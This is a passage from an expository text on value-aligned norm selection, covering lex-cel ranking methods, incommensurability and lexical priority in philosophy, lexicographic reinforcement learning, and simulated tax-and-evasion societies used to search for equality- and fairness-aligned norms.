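| Refuse the elderly | High demotion (−0.8) | High promotion (0.8) |

Admitting the young and refusing the elderly are the only two norms that form a sound system together. In the yes-or-no record, both admission norms promote the right to life and both refusal norms promote austerity. This pair therefore has one norm promoting each value, so it ranks above the single norm of admitting everybody. As a result, the method selects a system that refuses elderly patients, even though the society values life most.

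The weighted method does better but still does not admit everybody. With weights of 1 and 0.5, admitting everybody scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while admitting the young scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Admitting only the young would leave the hospital with no norm for elderly patients. Admitting everybody would win if the right to life weighed more than about 2.7 times as much as austerity, but the ranking does not determine that ratio.

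Multi-criteria lex-cel, the 2023 method, replaces yes and no with ordered grades such as the five from high demotion to high promotion. Each grade other than neutral has a sign and a strength, here 1 or 2. For a class κ of equally ranked values, the net alignment of norm n at strength s is

$$na(n,\kappa,s)=\#\{\text{values in }\kappa\text{ promoted at }s\}-\#\{\text{values in }\kappa\text{ demoted at }s\}$$

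A norm's profile lists these numbers from the strongest grade to the weakest, first for the top class of values and then for each lower class. The method again compares profiles lexicographically. One high promotion therefore outweighs any number of ordinary ones within the same class, although promotions and demotions of equal strength can cancel out. The original lex-cel is the special case with only two grades, neutral and a single level of promotion.

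The profiles in the hospital example are:

- admit everybody: ((1, 0), (−1, 0));
- admit the young: ((0, 1), (0, −1));
- refuse everybody and refuse the elderly: ((−1, 0), (1, 0)).

Serramia and colleagues decide which norms are beneficial by comparing each one with an imaginary norm that is neutral on every value and so has a profile of zeros. Both refusal norms rank below it, so the method discards them. It then applies anti-lex-cel and the integer program to the two that remain. The norm of admitting everybody generalises the norm of admitting the young, so the system can include only one of them, and the method selects admitting everybody.

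This is a better result, but it depends on the grades. Suppose an official grades admitting the young as a high promotion of the right to life too. Its profile becomes ((1, 0), (0, −1)), which ties with admitting everybody on the right to life and beats it on austerity. The hospital then admits only the young, the same outcome that Serramia and colleagues criticise in the weighted method. They argue that verbal grades are easier to assign than numbers and less open to bias. That is plausible, but they do not test it on decision-makers, and here changing one grade by a single step on a five-point scale changes who is admitted.

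The 2023 method also keeps strict priority among values, so a norm that slightly promotes the top value counts as beneficial even if it strongly demotes every other value. Whether this priority is morally defensible is a separate question.

Serramia and colleagues also apply the method to ten projects from Barcelona's 2021 participatory budget, with an invented budget of €2.5 million and an invented ranking of values that puts green spaces first and sport last. Funding projects in order of votes would spend €2.45 million on only two of them, a park and a sports facility. The method drops the sports facility, keeps the park and adds seven other projects, for €2.2 million in total. These eight projects also have the most total votes of any selection within the budget, so maximising total votes would have produced the same result without the ranking of values.

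Serramia and colleagues left it to future work to find axioms that single out multi-criteria lex-cel, as other axioms do for lex-cel and anti-lex-cel. This is difficult partly because grades need new axioms, which classic social choice theory does not provide.

Suzuki extends the original lex-cel to several rankings of groups at once. A university, for example, might rank teams of researchers by their economics papers, their mathematics papers and their teaching. In norm selection, the separate rankings could come from citizens who order the values differently. One natural requirement is that if x comes out ahead of y in two separate collections of rankings, x should also be ahead in the combined collection. Suzuki studies three families of such requirements and proves that any two of them conflict given some natural axioms, such as neutrality. None of the three allows an extension of lex-cel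 that preserves its basic properties.

Suzuki's solution, Pareto-extension lex-cel, satisfies weaker versions of the requirements. It follows a rule by the economist Amartya Sen that demands less consistency from the final ranking. In Suzuki's framework, the final ranking must compare every pair of individuals but need not be transitive, so x could tie with y, and y with z, while x ranks above z. Anti-lex-cel could not use such a ranking directly, because it needs norms that fall into distinct classes.

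## Strict priority or numerical weights when values are incommensurable

The weighted method requires an exchange rate between values, while the methods based on lex-cel rank values strictly and so do not need one. People who distrust exchange rates often say that values such as liberty and safety are incommensurable. That alone does not justify a strict ranking, because people use "incommensurable" for at least three different claims, and these claims support different methods.

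### What people mean by "incommensurable"

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls values incommensurable only when they have no common unit. If fairness and pleasure are incommensurable, fairness cannot be 20 units more valuable than pleasure. The weak version of the claim that values are incommensurable is that no single unit measures all of them, and the strong version is that no two values share a unit. Even the weak version is a problem for a weighted sum over ten values, since the sum treats all of them as amounts of one thing.

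However, people can rank things without a common unit. Someone can put safety before comfort without being able to say how much more safety matters. So the lack of a common unit does not show that options are incomparable. Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them. Chang adds that options are comparable or incomparable only in a particular respect. Two careers could be incomparable for a person's well-being even though one clearly offers more financial security.

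The terminology varies a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), applies "incommensurable" to any two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's usage is more convenient for norm selection, because whether there is a common unit and whether there is a ranking affect different parts of the method.

The third claim is that one value has lexical priority over another, meaning that any amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. The philosopher James Griffin calls this trumping. It is a strong comparison, so it is nearly the opposite of incomparability. Each value can still have its own precise scale.

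A disagreement between Chang and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz suggests a way to tell priority from incomparability. Raz imagines someone who is indignant at being offered a lot of money to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks this person regards companionship and money as incomparable rather than valuing companionship more, because if companionship were worth more, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang replies that incomparability is symmetric but people's attitudes here are not, since they would refuse to sell a friendship but would gladly pay for one if they could. By the same test, residents who would never give up a liberty for lower taxes, but would accept higher taxes for more liberty, are giving liberty priority.

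### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some options cannot be ranked in the usual way compares an option with a slightly better version of itself. Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. For a choice between norms, let A be a rule that bars close at midnight, which protects residents' sleep, and B a rule that they close at three, which is better for nightlife. A+ is the midnight rule with ten extra minutes to finish drinks. The argument, which Chang named, then runs as follows:

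1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, which contradicts the third premise.

A value alignment score cannot represent this pattern. If A and B have different scores, one of them is better, and if they have the same score, A+ is better than B. A lexicographic ordering cannot represent it either, because it also ranks every pair of options as better, worse or tied. Strict priority avoids exchange rates, but it still misrepresents a resident who sincerely cannot rank the two closing times.

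Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. Some think that one option is better or the options are equal, and we just don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think that "better than" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability in the encyclopedia's sense, but philosophers have proposed many counterexamples to the principle behind his argument.

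Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her best-known argument compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Neither man seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang argues that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so he must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". It would then resemble the old argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing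 one grain never turns a heap into something else.

A designer of norms does not have to settle this debate, but the answer affects how to handle a hard case. If the problem is ignorance, the town should find out more about noise and nightlife before deciding. If the problem is vagueness, several weights are equally acceptable and choosing one is false precision. If the options are on a par, the town may choose either.

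### Rawls and strict priority

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the best-known defence of lexical priority. His principles of justice put equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the economic position of the worst-off third. Rawls wanted definite priorities because people who weigh principles by intuition have no way to settle a dispute when their intuitions differ.

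In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper gives examples of trades that Rawls's ordering forbids, including a hereditary but benevolent aristocracy and a law that pays benefits to needy people in return for barring them from running for election. A large enough payment could justify the second trade under finite weights, but no payment could under Rawls's ordering. Many people would see this as a point in the ordering's favour.

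Rawls, however, gives liberty a different kind of priority from the one the lexicographic method gives civility. He recognises that a strict ordering seems extreme, and says that the earlier principles need to be limited requirements that a society can satisfy, because otherwise the later ones would never matter. For example, a country can grant everyone the vote and then turn to the economy. But some further rule could almost always increase civility, so a method that maximises it first may use timeliness only to break ties.

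Rawls also conceded, in his Tanner Lecture on Human Values, that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had found two serious gaps in his account. Rawls had not sufficiently explained why people would agree to the priority of the basic liberties, and he had given no satisfactory criterion for specifying those liberties in constitutions and laws. The second gap also matters for norm selection, because ranking liberty first does not determine what to do when one person's freedom of speech threatens another's fair trial.

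### Why strict priority amounts to infinite weight

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that some lexicographic orderings cannot be represented by numerical scores. If the amounts of two values can vary continuously, no function that gives each option a single real number, whether a weighted sum or any other formula, reproduces the lexicographic ordering.

To prove this, let (t, b) be an option with amount t of the top value and amount b of the lower one, both between 0 and 1, and suppose a suitable function u exists. For every t, the option (t, 1) is better than (t, 0), so there is a gap between u(t, 0) and u(t, 1) that contains a fraction. If s is greater than t, then (s, 0) is better than (t, 1), so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for t. We can therefore choose a different fraction for each t. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so u cannot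 exist.

The problem disappears when the list of options is finite. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference between any two options on the top value, and D the largest difference on the lower value. If the lower value has a weight of 1, any weight

$$w>\frac{D}{\delta}$$

on the top value reproduces the lexicographic ordering, because even the smallest gain on the top value then outweighs the largest possible loss below. The integer coefficients in the previous section use the same idea, with numbers of norms instead of degrees of promotion.

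Norms that set an adjustable number are closer to Debreu's case. Suppose a town ranks safety above mobility and can set any speed limit, and every reduction makes the roads slightly safer. Strict priority then gives a speed limit of zero. Any finite weight on safety allows a compromise, but whether the town gets one depends on how fast safety and mobility change with the speed limit.

### The civility game under different weights

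In the public civility game, let timeliness have a weight of 1 and civility a weight of w. The promotion scores from the earlier section then give these totals:

- may kick garbage aside: 1 − w;
- no norm: 0;
- must clean up garbage in the way: 0.4w − 0.5;
- must clean up all garbage in sight: 0.5w − 1.

| Weight of civility | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Permit kicking garbage aside |
| 1 to 1.25 | No norm |
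| 1.25 to 5 | Oblige agents to clean up garbage in their way |
| Above 5 | Oblige agents to clean up all garbage in sight |

At each boundary the two neighbouring choices tie, so both duties score 1.5 when w is 5, for example. Serramia and colleagues list only the three single norms as sound systems, although the empty system also meets their definition. If the empty system were excluded, the choice would switch directly from the permission to the milder duty at a weight of about 1.07.

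The lexicographic choice is the duty to clean up everything in sight, because it has the highest civility score, 0.5. The general bound above guarantees this choice for weights over 2/0.1 = 20, but in this example any weight over 5 produces it.

Any weight above 1 ranks civility first, so the ranking alone allows three results, including having no norm. The formula of Serramia and colleagues gives civility a weight of 2 and selects the milder duty, while strict priority selects the stricter one. To choose between the two duties, a society has to decide whether 0.1 more civility is worth 0.5 less timeliness.

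The weight that imitates strict priority also depends on which candidates are on the list. Suppose someone adds a duty to clean up everything in sight except small scraps, with scores of 0.49 for civility and −0.6 for timeliness. With a weight of 10 on civility, the new duty scores 4.3 and beats the duty to clean up everything, which scores 4. The lexicographic method still ranks the duty to clean up everything higher, and matching that ranking now takes a weight above 40. A designer who wants strict priority should therefore compute the weights from the final list, or compare the values one at a time.

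### What the weights hide

A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores it multiplies. Halving all the civility scores preserves their order but doubles the boundaries in the table to 2, 2.5 and 10. "Civility matters twice as much as timeliness" is therefore incomplete without a definition of what a full point of each value stands for. The lexicographic choice of a single norm would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores within each value. This is probably the best technical argument for strict priority when the scores are little more than grades.

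Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that value judgements enter an optimisation as soon as someone specifies its objective, because that person decides which goals to include and how much each one counts. They also warn that acting on an answer isn't justified just because a solver found it. In the civility game, an official who reports only that "the optimal norm is the duty to clean up garbage in one's way" leaves out the choice of 2 instead of 6.

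The same criticism applies to strict priority, which involves an even more extreme judgement. In Chang's example, an emergency-room doctor could efficiently save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16, and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. If life had strict priority over the pleasure of eating, this would be a mistake. Hardly anyone believes it is, even among people who would say that life matters more than food.

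Defenders of weights can reply that a visible exchange rate is better than a hidden one, and that a town can publish the result along with the boundaries, the weights at which the selected duty changes. Residents may have no opinion about whether w should be 2 or 4, and in this game they don't need one, because both weights select the same duty. A disagreement about w matters only when the weights residents prefer fall on different sides of a boundary.

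### Thresholds and tie bands

A threshold keeps some priority for the top value without maximising it. The town could require a civility score of at least 0.3 and then choose the norm with the best timeliness score, which would be the milder duty. If the minimum were 0.45, only the stricter duty would qualify. If it were 0, the town would enact no norm.

This is close to what Rawls had in mind, and people often find it easier to state a minimum standard than an exchange rate. But someone has to choose the threshold, and a small difference in score can then decide whether a norm passes. A norm with a civility score of 0.29 fails even if it would save everyone an hour a day. A threshold can also limit how far one value takes priority over another. Chang describes moderate versions of duty-based ethics in which duties override good consequences until the stakes are high enough, as when breaking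 a duty would prevent a nuclear war.

A tie band instead ignores small differences on the top value. Suppose the town treats two norms as tied on civility if their scores differ by at most 0.15, and lets timeliness decide between them. The milder duty then beats the stricter one, since their civility scores of 0.4 and 0.5 count as tied. But comparing norms in pairs like this can produce a cycle. Suppose a third norm is a duty to clean up garbage in one's way unless one is already late, and it scores 0.3 for civility and −0.2 for timeliness. It beats the milder duty on timeliness, and the milder duty beats the stricter one, but the stricter duty beats the third norm because their civility scores differ by 0.2. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of cycle in human choices in 1969.

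A method can avoid the circle by measuring the band from the highest civility score. It then keeps the stricter and milder duties, which score within 0.15 of the highest, and selects the milder one for its timeliness. However, the result also depends on norms it does not select. If someone withdraws the stricter duty, the highest score falls to 0.4, the new duty comes within the band, and the method selects it. An official who prefers the more lenient rule could get it by removing the strictest proposal from the list.

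### Strict priority in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Programs with several goals usually add up the rewards with weights, which raises the problem of exchange rates again. In *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed comparing the rewards in a fixed order instead. Later researchers added thresholds, so that a goal stops counting once the program expects to reach a satisfactory level of it.

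*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for strict priority and proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal behaviour under certain conditions. In the variant that estimates each action's long-run reward, the program first keeps the actions whose estimates for the top goal are within a small tolerance of the best. It then chooses among these by the second goal, and so on down the list. In safety applications, the program first keeps the expected penalty for unsafe behaviour low and then maximises its ordinary reward.

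The tolerance treats options that are close enough to the best one as tied, and it is hard to avoid when an agent learns from experience. Learned estimates are noisy, so two equally safe actions almost never have exactly the same estimate. Without a tolerance, random errors in the safety estimates would decide nearly every choice. But a loss that is harmless in one action can add up over many. If a robot gives up 0.01 of expected safety at each of 1,000 steps, it could lose as much as 10 in total, so a designer has to limit the loss over the whole task.

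*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses finite weights to get strict priority in an AI system that people should be able to correct or switch off. The system has five objectives: deference to people, keeping the off-switch available, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and the reward for its task. The weights are far enough apart that the earlier objectives dominate the later ones. The task reward is bounded, which matters because, as the formula D/δ shows, no finite weight could outweigh an unlimited reward. Nayebi also proves a limit on the probability of violating the safety objectives when the system has learned them imperfectly. Such proofs show that the priorities can hold in a model of the system, but someone still has to decide whether they are the right priorities.

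### Keeping every undominated option

A method could also leave values unranked and return several norm systems instead of one. Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. If two options are incomparable, neither meets the first standard, but both meet the second.

One norm system dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The dominance method discards the dominated systems and lets people choose among the rest. Unlike the weighted method, it does not require a complete ranking of the values.

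However, the set of undominated choices can be too large to help. In the civility game, none of the four choices, which include doing nothing, dominates another. A range of weights narrows the set. If residents agree only that civility matters more than timeliness, the permission drops out and three choices remain. If they agree that the weight is between 2 and 10, only the two duties remain. If they agree that it is between 2 and 4, only the milder duty remains.

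Weights can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose three incompatible norms score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two values. Neither of the others dominates the third norm, but no choice of weights makes it the best, because one of the other two always has a higher weighted total. A town that wants to consider such compromises should look at all the undominated norms before it applies any weights.

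Comparing norms under each weight separately is important when the weights span a range. The philosopher Joshua Gert suggested representing an item's value as an interval and calling one item better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. With weights from 2 to 10, the milder duty scores between 0.3 and 3.5. A slightly quicker version, with −0.45 for timeliness, scores between 0.35 and 3.55. The intervals overlap, so under Gert's rule the quicker version does not count as better, although it scores higher under every weight. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, also rejects Gert's rule and doubts that intervals can represent parity at all.

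Comparing options under each weight also gives an answer to a puzzle about risk from Caspar Hare. Suppose a town finds a theatre and a museum incomparable. Under rule X, a coin toss gives it a slightly improved theatre on heads and a slightly improved museum on tails. Under rule Y, it gets the ordinary museum on heads and the ordinary theatre on tails. X's result is not better than Y's however the coin lands, but X has a higher average score under every weight, so X ranks above Y by this method. Hare also recommends X, but other philosophers disagree.

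The definition of dominance needs some care when people cannot fully rank options even under a single value. Hedden shows that requiring an option to be "not worse" in the remaining respects, instead of "at least as good", leads to circles. For example, a town might compare these four plans for its east and west districts, where each plus marks a small improvement:

| Plan | East | West |
|---|---|---|
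| 1 | Theatre+ | Museum |
| 2 | Theatre | Theatre+ |
| 3 | Museum+ | Theatre |
| 4 | Museum | Museum+ |

If no theatre is better or worse than any museum, plan 1 is better than plan 2 for one district and not worse for the other. The same is true of plan 2 over plan 3, plan 3 over plan 4, and plan 4 over plan 1, so the "not worse" rule would discard all four. Requiring "at least as good" avoids this, because when people cannot rank a theatre and a museum, neither is at least as good as the other.

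Repeated choices can also lead to a worse outcome. A council might replace a theatre with a slightly smaller museum, and later replace the museum with a theatre slightly smaller than the original. The council judges neither replacement to be a change for the worse, but it ends up with a worse theatre than it started with. Broome thinks that such a change is not irrational if the council really has repudiated its earlier choice. A simple safeguard is for the council to record the options it gives up and never adopt an option that is worse than one of them.

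### Choosing a method that fits the disagreement

Strict priority respects the views of people who can rank values but reject any common unit. It is appropriate if they would refuse every trade between two values, which they probably wouldn't for most pairs. When they want to protect a minimum of liberty or safety, a threshold fits better than strict priority. Weights suit people who accept trades and can say roughly where they would stop. When people cannot rank the options at all, only the undominated set represents this accurately, but somebody has to make the final choice by other means, such as a vote.

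Ranking or weighting values, as these methods do, does not by itself protect individuals. Rawls held that a benefit to one person cannot compensate another for a hardship. A town that gives safety strict priority could still make one street more dangerous to make the rest of the town safer, because the method compares totals for each value without recording who gains and who loses. Preventing this would require a separate safety score for each group of residents, or a hard constraint that sets a minimum for everyone.

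## Designing norms by simulating their effects

The selection methods described so far choose from a finished list of norms, so they cannot set a tax rate or the size of a fine unless someone lists every possible figure as a separate candidate. In 2021 Montes and Sierra proposed giving each norm adjustable parameters, simulating a society under them, and searching for the parameters whose results best satisfy a value. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, extended the method to pairs of values.

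The designer chooses the variables that describe the society, writes the norms and the allowed range of each parameter, expresses each value as a function of the society's state, and picks a search algorithm. The simulation calculates how far a norm promotes a value, so nobody has to judge this in advance.

### A society of taxpayers and evaders

Montes and Sierra's example has 200 agents, each with a random initial wealth between 0 and 100. The model ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, from group 1 (the poorest) to group 5 (the richest). Ten agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax, and the other 190 always pay. In each round the agents pay part of their wealth into a common fund. The fund grows by 5% and then goes back to all agents, including the evaders. Four norms regulate this:

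- **Tax (n1):** the fraction of their wealth that members of each group pay.
- **Redistribution (n2):** the fraction of the fund that each group receives and splits equally among its members. The five fractions must add up to 1.
- **Detection (n3):** the probability of catching an evader in a given round. It cannot exceed 0.5, since real tax authorities also struggle to catch people.
- **Fine (n4):** the additional fraction that a caught evader pays on top of the tax. Nobody can lose more than they have.

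Twelve numbers therefore define a norm system. The four norms govern different parts of the same round, so they cannot conflict, and soundness does not need to be checked.

The two values are equality and fairness. Equality depends on the Gini index GI, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one agent has everything. Fairness here means that evaders end up poor. For a state s of the society,

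$$f_{eq}(s)=1-2\,GI(s),\qquad f_{fair}(s)=2\,\frac{\text{evaders in group 1}}{\text{all evaders}}-1$$

Both functions run from −1 to 1. The alignment of a norm system N with a value v is the expected score of the final state:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}=\mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\mathrm{out}(P_N))\right]$$

P_N is a random path of the society under N, and out returns the last state of that path. The program estimates this by averaging 500 runs of ten rounds each. The earlier formula of Sierra and colleagues averaged preferences over every step of a path, while this one uses only the final state. Montes and Sierra mention that a designer could instead use the average or worst score along the path.

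Without taxes, equality scores 0.34 and fairness −0.59. These are the initial state's scores, when the Gini index is about a third and about a fifth of the evaders happen to be in the poorest group.

To find good parameters, Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with 100 random norm systems. To choose each parent, it draws two systems at random and keeps the better-aligned one. It then blends two parents' parameters to produce new norm systems. The five best systems of each generation replace the five worst of the next, so the best result is never lost. The search ends after 500 generations, after 50 without improvement, or once a system scores above 0.9.

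The algorithm suits a simulation because it needs only scores, not a formula for how alignment changes with each parameter. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best norms, and a search set to stop at 0.9 ends there even if better norms exist.

### The norms that the search found

Montes and Sierra ran separate searches for equality and for fairness. A third search maximised the product of the two alignment scores, with a minus sign if both were negative so that two bad scores didn't multiply into a good one. The product is high only when both scores are high, since two scores of 0.5 give only 0.25. A fourth search maximised the lower of the two scores.

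| | Equality | Fairness | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, groups 1 to 5 (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Share of fund, groups 1 to 5 (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Detection | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alignment with equality | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
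| Alignment with fairness | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Alignment with the product | −0.26 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The equality norms reduce inequality, as expected. At the start, average wealth in the five groups is about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If everyone paid, the average member of group 1 would go from 10 to about 23 in the first round, and the average member of group 5 from 90 to about 76. After ten rounds, the Gini index is only about 0.025.

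Under the fairness norms, an evader has a 99.7% chance of being caught at least once in ten rounds. An evader caught while in group 4 or 5 loses everything, because the tax and the fine together exceed its wealth. It then falls into group 1, which receives only 2% of the fund, and it has little chance of getting out.

However, the tax code traps honest poor people too. If everyone paid in the first round, the average member of group 1 would go from 10 to 13, while the average member of group 3 would go from 50 to 92. Group 1 always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are punished along with them. The fairness score does not depend on how well these 30 do. The search optimized the formula correctly, but few people would call the resulting tax code fair.

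### How much each norm contributes

The Shapley value, which the section on measuring promotion used to divide the joint effect of a speed limit and number plates, shows which norms produce these results. For norm nᵢ and value v it is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{N'\subseteq N\setminus\{n_i\}}\frac{|N'|!\,(|N|-|N'|-1)!}{|N|!}\left(\mathrm{Algn}_{N'\cup\{n_i\},v}-\mathrm{Algn}_{N',v}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the gain from adding the norm to a subset N′ of the other norms. The fraction weights the eight possible subsets so that all 24 orders of adding the four norms count equally.

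A society always has some tax rate, even if it is zero, so "removing" a norm means resetting its parameters to a baseline. Montes and Sierra set taxes, detection and fines to zero and give each group a fifth of the fund, so nobody's wealth changes under the baseline. They prove that the Shapley values add up to the norm system's alignment minus the baseline's. For equality, this sum is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61.

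| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column covers the norms the search found for that target. Taxes account for most of the gain in equality. For fairness, how the fund is shared out matters about as much as catching and fining evaders, even though the sharing also affects agents who don't evade.

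Montes and Sierra conclude from the first column that wealth gaps shrink as soon as the taxes are collected, before the money is paid back. This seems mistaken. A tax that takes the same fraction from everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the equality norms come fairly close to such a tax. With the group averages above, collecting the taxes lowers the index only from 0.32 to 0.31, and paying the money back lowers it to 0.21. Redistribution has a very small Shapley value because its baseline is already an equal split and the search chose something similar. The value therefore measures the benefit of departing from an equal split, not the benefit of redistributing at all.

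The zero for taxes in the last column also does not prove that taxes have no effect. A Shapley value of zero proves that only if the norm system is monotone, meaning that adding a norm never lowers alignment. Montes and Sierra checked every combination and found that only the equality norms are monotone. In the product system, taxes could raise alignment in some combinations and lower it in others. The published figures also contain an error, since the four values add up to 0.83 but Montes and Sierra report a sum of 0.88. The difference is too large to come from rounding, so the true value for taxes might not be zero.

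### Whether one norm system can serve several values

Shapley values compare norms under a fixed value. To compare values under fixed norms, Montes and Sierra call a set of values V compatible to degree d under a norm system N if

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}\ge d\quad\text{for every } v\in V$$

The highest such d is the lowest alignment with any of the values. Equality and fairness are therefore compatible to degree −0.28 under the equality norms, 0.60 under the fairness norms and 0.71 under the product norms. Pursuing fairness also reduced inequality, because the fairness norms impoverished many honest agents, which narrowed the distribution of wealth, but pursuing equality did little to punish evaders.

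The fourth search looked for the highest possible compatibility:

$$N^{\ddagger}=\arg\max_{N}\ \min_{v\in V}\ \mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}$$

It reached 0.74 for both equality and fairness. That is 0.03 higher for equality but 0.14 lower for fairness than with the product norms, and Montes and Sierra admit that one could see it as little improvement. The resulting society splits into two clusters, one above a wealth of 50 and one below, with all the evaders in the lower one. The Gini index is only about 0.13 because each cluster is narrow, although a division into two classes is hardly what people mean by equality.

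The result of maximising the lowest alignment depends on how the designer scaled each value, so the problem of choosing weights remains. A score of 0.74 means a Gini index of 0.13 for equality and 87% of evaders in the poorest group for fairness, and there is no obvious reason to treat these as equally good. If the designer had written equality as 1 − 4·GI, with a minimum of −1, the same society would score only 0.48 on equality, and the search would have to move towards norms that produce more equality.

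### Searching for many compromises and voting on one

A search can also return a set of compromises and leave the choice among them until later. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) treat each value as a separate goal and use evolutionary algorithms to look for undominated norm systems, the kind discussed in the previous section. This approach suits a society whose groups hold different values, because the regulator does not have to combine those values first. The regulator still has to know every group's values, and the model treats them as fixed and equally important.

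Riad and colleagues reuse the tax society with 200 citizens and a random number of evaders. One scenario has only equality and fairness. The other has five values:

- the government values equality;
- group 3 values fairness, meaning that evaders end up poor;
- group 5 wants as large a share of total wealth as possible;
- group 4 wants its gain in each round to be as large as possible relative to the fund;
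- group 1 wants a low tax rate for itself.

Group 2 holds no value of its own, which lets the researchers see how other people's values affect it. The last three "values" are the interests of particular groups, so the second scenario is closer to bargaining over money than to a moral disagreement.

The choice of algorithm made a large difference. Riad and colleagues ran four algorithms 30 times each and measured hypervolume, which is larger when the solutions are better and cover more of the possible trade-offs. With two values, NSGA-II averaged 0.90, SPEA2 and MOEA/DD both averaged 0.86, and MOMBI2 averaged 0.03. With five values, MOEA/DD and MOMBI2 did best, at 0.39 and 0.38, and NSGA-II came last at 0.32. A designer who tried only one algorithm might wrongly conclude that two values conflict because the search failed to find a good compromise.

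The solutions show what the other groups would lose if one group's priority came first. In the system that does best on equality, the richest group holds 20% of all wealth, exactly its proportional share. In the system that does best for the richest group, it holds 99.9%, and equality falls to −0.60. But the fairness figures are unusable because some are as high as 7, and the score cannot exceed 1 by definition.

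A later version of the study by Riad and colleagues adds a vote to pick a single solution. Each citizen randomly picks one norm as its priority and votes for the solution with the highest figure for that norm. For taxes and redistribution, only the figure for the citizen's own group counts. The solution with the most votes wins.

This procedure has little to do with the values that the search tried to satisfy. Members of group 3 value fairness, but they vote on a norm that they picked at random. As Riad and colleagues describe the rule, a citizen who picks the tax norm would vote for the highest tax on its own group. In the five-value scenario, the winning solution taxes the poorest group at 71%, more than any other group, although a low tax was all that group wanted. It would make more sense for citizens to vote for the solution that scores best on their own values, since the search has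 already computed those scores.

The winning solutions also break the rules of the model:

| | Two values | Five values | Limit in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 92% | 96% | 50% |
| Shares of the fund, total | 276% | 372% | 100% |
| Equality | 0.86 | 0.76 | |
| Fairness | 0.80 | 0.80 | |

The totals might be harmless if the program rescales the shares before paying out the fund, but rescaling cannot explain the detection rates. Riad and colleagues conclude that their two-value solution improves on the work of Montes and Sierra because it does well on both values at once. The comparison is unfair because punishing evaders is much easier when the government catches 92% of them in each round. It also covers only the norms for a single value, leaving out the product norms, which reached 0.88 for fairness and 0.71 for equality within the limit on detection. Riad and colleagues also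 list the fairness of the equality norms as 0 instead of −0.28.

### When agents respond to the norms

All these results assume that agents behave the same way whatever the norms are. Honest agents pay even if the tax is 79%, and the number of evaders does not depend on whether evasion is profitable. Montes and Sierra made this assumption to keep the example simple. They expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason and on the mix of agents in the society.

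The results suggest how serious this could be. Under the product norms, an honest member of group 2 pays 79% of its wealth in each round, and members of groups 3 to 5 pay between 56% and 65%. The government catches an evader 31% of the time and can take at most everything it has, so an evader expects to lose no more than 31% of its wealth per round and still receives its share of the fund. Any agent outside the poorest group would therefore evade if it cared about its average loss.

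The other norm systems have similar problems. An evader can expect to lose at most 45%. Groups 4 and 5 pay more than that under the fairness norms, as do groups 2, 3 and 5 under the norms with the highest compatibility. Even under the equality norms, most evaders finished as the richest agents in the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot.

If the honest agents followed this incentive, the fund would shrink and the fairness score would stop working. Group 1 has room for only 40 agents, so with 100 evaders the score could not rise above −0.2 however well the government enforced the law. Montes and Sierra point out that the formula would need to change if evaders outnumbered the places in the poorest group.

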